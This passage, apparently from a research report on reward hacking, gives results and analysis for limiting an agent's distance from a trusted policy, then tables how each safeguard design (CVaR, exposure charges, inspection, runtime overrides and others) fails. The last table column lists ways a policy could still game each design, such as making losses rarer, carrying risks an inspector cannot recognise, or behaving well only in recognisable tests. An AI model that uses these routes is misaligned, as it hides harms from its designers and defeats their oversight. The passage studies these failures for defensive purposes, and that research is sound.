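| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a limit on how far they could move from the trusted policy, every agent did much worse than that policy. In the insulin task, small changes in dosing added up to dangerous glucose levels, which a penalty on actions did not prevent. In the pandemic task, staying close to the trusted policy limited the agent to only about a tenth of the possible improvement. These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, and finding that weight requires the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. None of the figures measures rare losses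 separately.

The limit works even if the cost signal omits a harm, as long as the designer knows how well the proxy matches the true reward. A hidden tail loss makes that match hard to estimate. Suppose the proxy has a standard deviation of 0.5 and captures everything except the loss of 1,000 described above. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is then 0.16, and λ should be 0.49. But a sample of 10,000 steps from the trusted policy has a 90% chance of containing no such loss. In that case the correlation appears perfect, so the formula sets λ to zero, which removes the limit.

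*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* goes further and trains the policy against the worst reward function that still has correlation r with the proxy. In five environments, its policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the original method. The new method has the same weakness as the original, because a correlation of 1 removes the penalty. Its guarantee also doesn't cover states that the trusted policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

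Both methods also accept whatever rare losses the trusted policy already causes. They need a good estimate of the distance, which in practice requires training a neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The network gets few examples of the rare states where a tail loss would arise.

### Comparing the designs

None of the designs in the table, including RAD and runtime overrides, reliably prevents every way of gaming the reward, so a designer would have to combine several. For example, an exposure charge can account for losses missing from the sample, and exponential utility can then give the largest of them enough weight, but both still need an accurate measure of harm.

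| Design | Risk measure gives the loss too little weight | Sample lacks the loss | Cost signal misses the loss | How a policy could still game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Partly closed | Open | Open | Make the loss rarer and larger |
| RAD | Partly closed | Open | Open | Offset a worse tail with improvements elsewhere |
| Exponential or power utility | Closed, unless clipping hides the loss | Open | Open | Keep the loss out of the sample or the record |
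| Exposure charge | Closed for listed scenarios | Closed for listed scenarios | Closed only if the designer measures harm separately | Move the loss outside the list, or cut risk before each check |
| Adversarial scenarios | Depends on the weight they get | Closed if the simulator can produce the loss | Open | Behave well only in recognisable tests |
| Inspection | Closed if the inspector recognises the risk | Closed if the inspector recognises the risk | Closed if the inspector recognises the risk | Carry a risk that the inspector cannot recognise |
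| Limit on distance from a trusted policy | Partly closed | Partly closed, if the correlation estimate is right | Partly closed, if the correlation estimate is right | Keep the trusted policy's own risks, or change rare behaviour that the distance estimate misses |
| Runtime override | Closed for dangers it detects | Closed for dangers it detects | Closed for dangers it detects | Rely on actions whose danger it fails to detect |
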